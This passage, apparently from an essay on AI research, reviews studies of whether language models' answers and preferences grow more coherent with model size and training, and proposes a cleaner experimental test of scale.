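Graham and colleagues tested newer models, including one from Anthropic's Claude Fable line. They wrote 175 short questions with either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer, so that any change in a model's answers would be unlikely to come from ambiguity or indifference. Each model answered each question 20 times in its own words. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into groups that contradicted each other.

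The score for each question is the entropy of these groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in a group. It is 0 if all the answers are compatible and 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

The researchers designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions, not preference cycles, and they don't claim it proves these models coherent. Scores this close to zero also can't differ much between small and large models.

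The study gives better evidence about training. Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow data, such as code with hidden security flaws. Fine-tuning doesn't change a network's size, but it raised the average entropy by 0.10 to 0.85. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Mixing in ordinary data restored the original coherence in versions trained on politically slanted economics answers. Two of the least coherent versions also scored 16 and 20 points lower on a mathematics test, so part of the damage was probably general. Still, a network large enough to be coherent can lose much of its coherence through training.

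### What else changes with size

The studies measure different properties and use different measures of scale:

| Study | Property | Measure of scale | Result as scale rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Cycles and fit to one scale of values | MMLU accuracy | More coherent |
| Wang and colleagues | Cycles in choices of tasks | Intelligence Index | Fewer cycles, but the trend is uncertain on professional work |
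| Bini and colleagues | Rational beliefs | Larger or newer model | More rational |
| Bini and colleagues | Rational preferences | Larger or newer model | Less rational |
| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error from variance | Parameters, in Qwen3 | Lower on easy questions, level or higher on hard ones |

These results can all be true, because a model may rank a broad list of outcomes in a stable order and still copy a human framing effect in a well-known problem. A cycle test also depends only on which option wins each pair, so it misses changes in the strength of a preference. The value ladders are sensitive to those changes, and Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement on them across three sizes of GPT-5.4.

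Some tests are too easy to show much of a trend. In Buchanan and Foster's study of investments, even Qwen 3 8B had almost no preference cycles once they corrected for order effects.

Capability scores such as MMLU reflect both a model's size and its training. Mazeika and colleagues' list of models includes 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. Any difference in coherence between these three can't come from the number of parameters, but it still contributes to the trend between coherence and MMLU score. The list contains only chat models, so the study also can't show how much of the trend was present before post-training.

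Distillation can hide an effect of model size on coherence, because a small model may learn from a large one a consistent ranking that it wouldn't have learned from ordinary text. This would also show that the small model had enough capacity for the ranking.

Larger models may also be learning the same preference ranking from similar text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values become more alike as MMLU scores rise, and they suggest overlapping pretraining data as the reason. If so, coherence could grow with scale because larger models absorb these shared values more thoroughly. A small model might learn the same ranking if its training emphasized it more.

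### A cleaner test of scale

A clean test would use models that differ only in size. Researchers would train each from scratch, without distillation, on the same text and with the same post-training. They would have to decide whether larger models should get more text, since a large model may need more to perform as well as it can. They would also need several training runs per size, because T5's framing scores varied considerably between random seeds.

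Mazeika and colleagues' list of models includes seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A trend in coherence within that family would be easier to attribute to size than one across 23 models from different developers, though it would still depend on how the developer trained each size.

The models would also have to be questioned in the same way, either all without reasoning or all with the same allowance of reasoning tokens. Each pair of options should appear many times in both orders, with a separate version that allows ties. Researchers could then separate coherence from decisiveness by comparing the number of observed cycles with the number expected from one noisy ranking. To test framing effects, they would need new problems that don't resemble famous experiments.

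Researchers comparing small and large models would have to measure how well the models choose as well as how consistently, since a model can be perfectly consistent by following a crude rule. For example, the prompt could state exactly how much a traveller values time and money, so that every choice between trains has a right answer.

Even if cycles became steadily rarer with size in such a test, this wouldn't prove that small networks must have them, because small networks might just be harder to train well. The next step would be to train a small network specifically for consistency and see whether it could match the large one without making worse choices. In the REPAIR experiment, training made an 8-billion-parameter model both more consistent and more accurate, which suggests that a small network can become more consistent without choosing worse.
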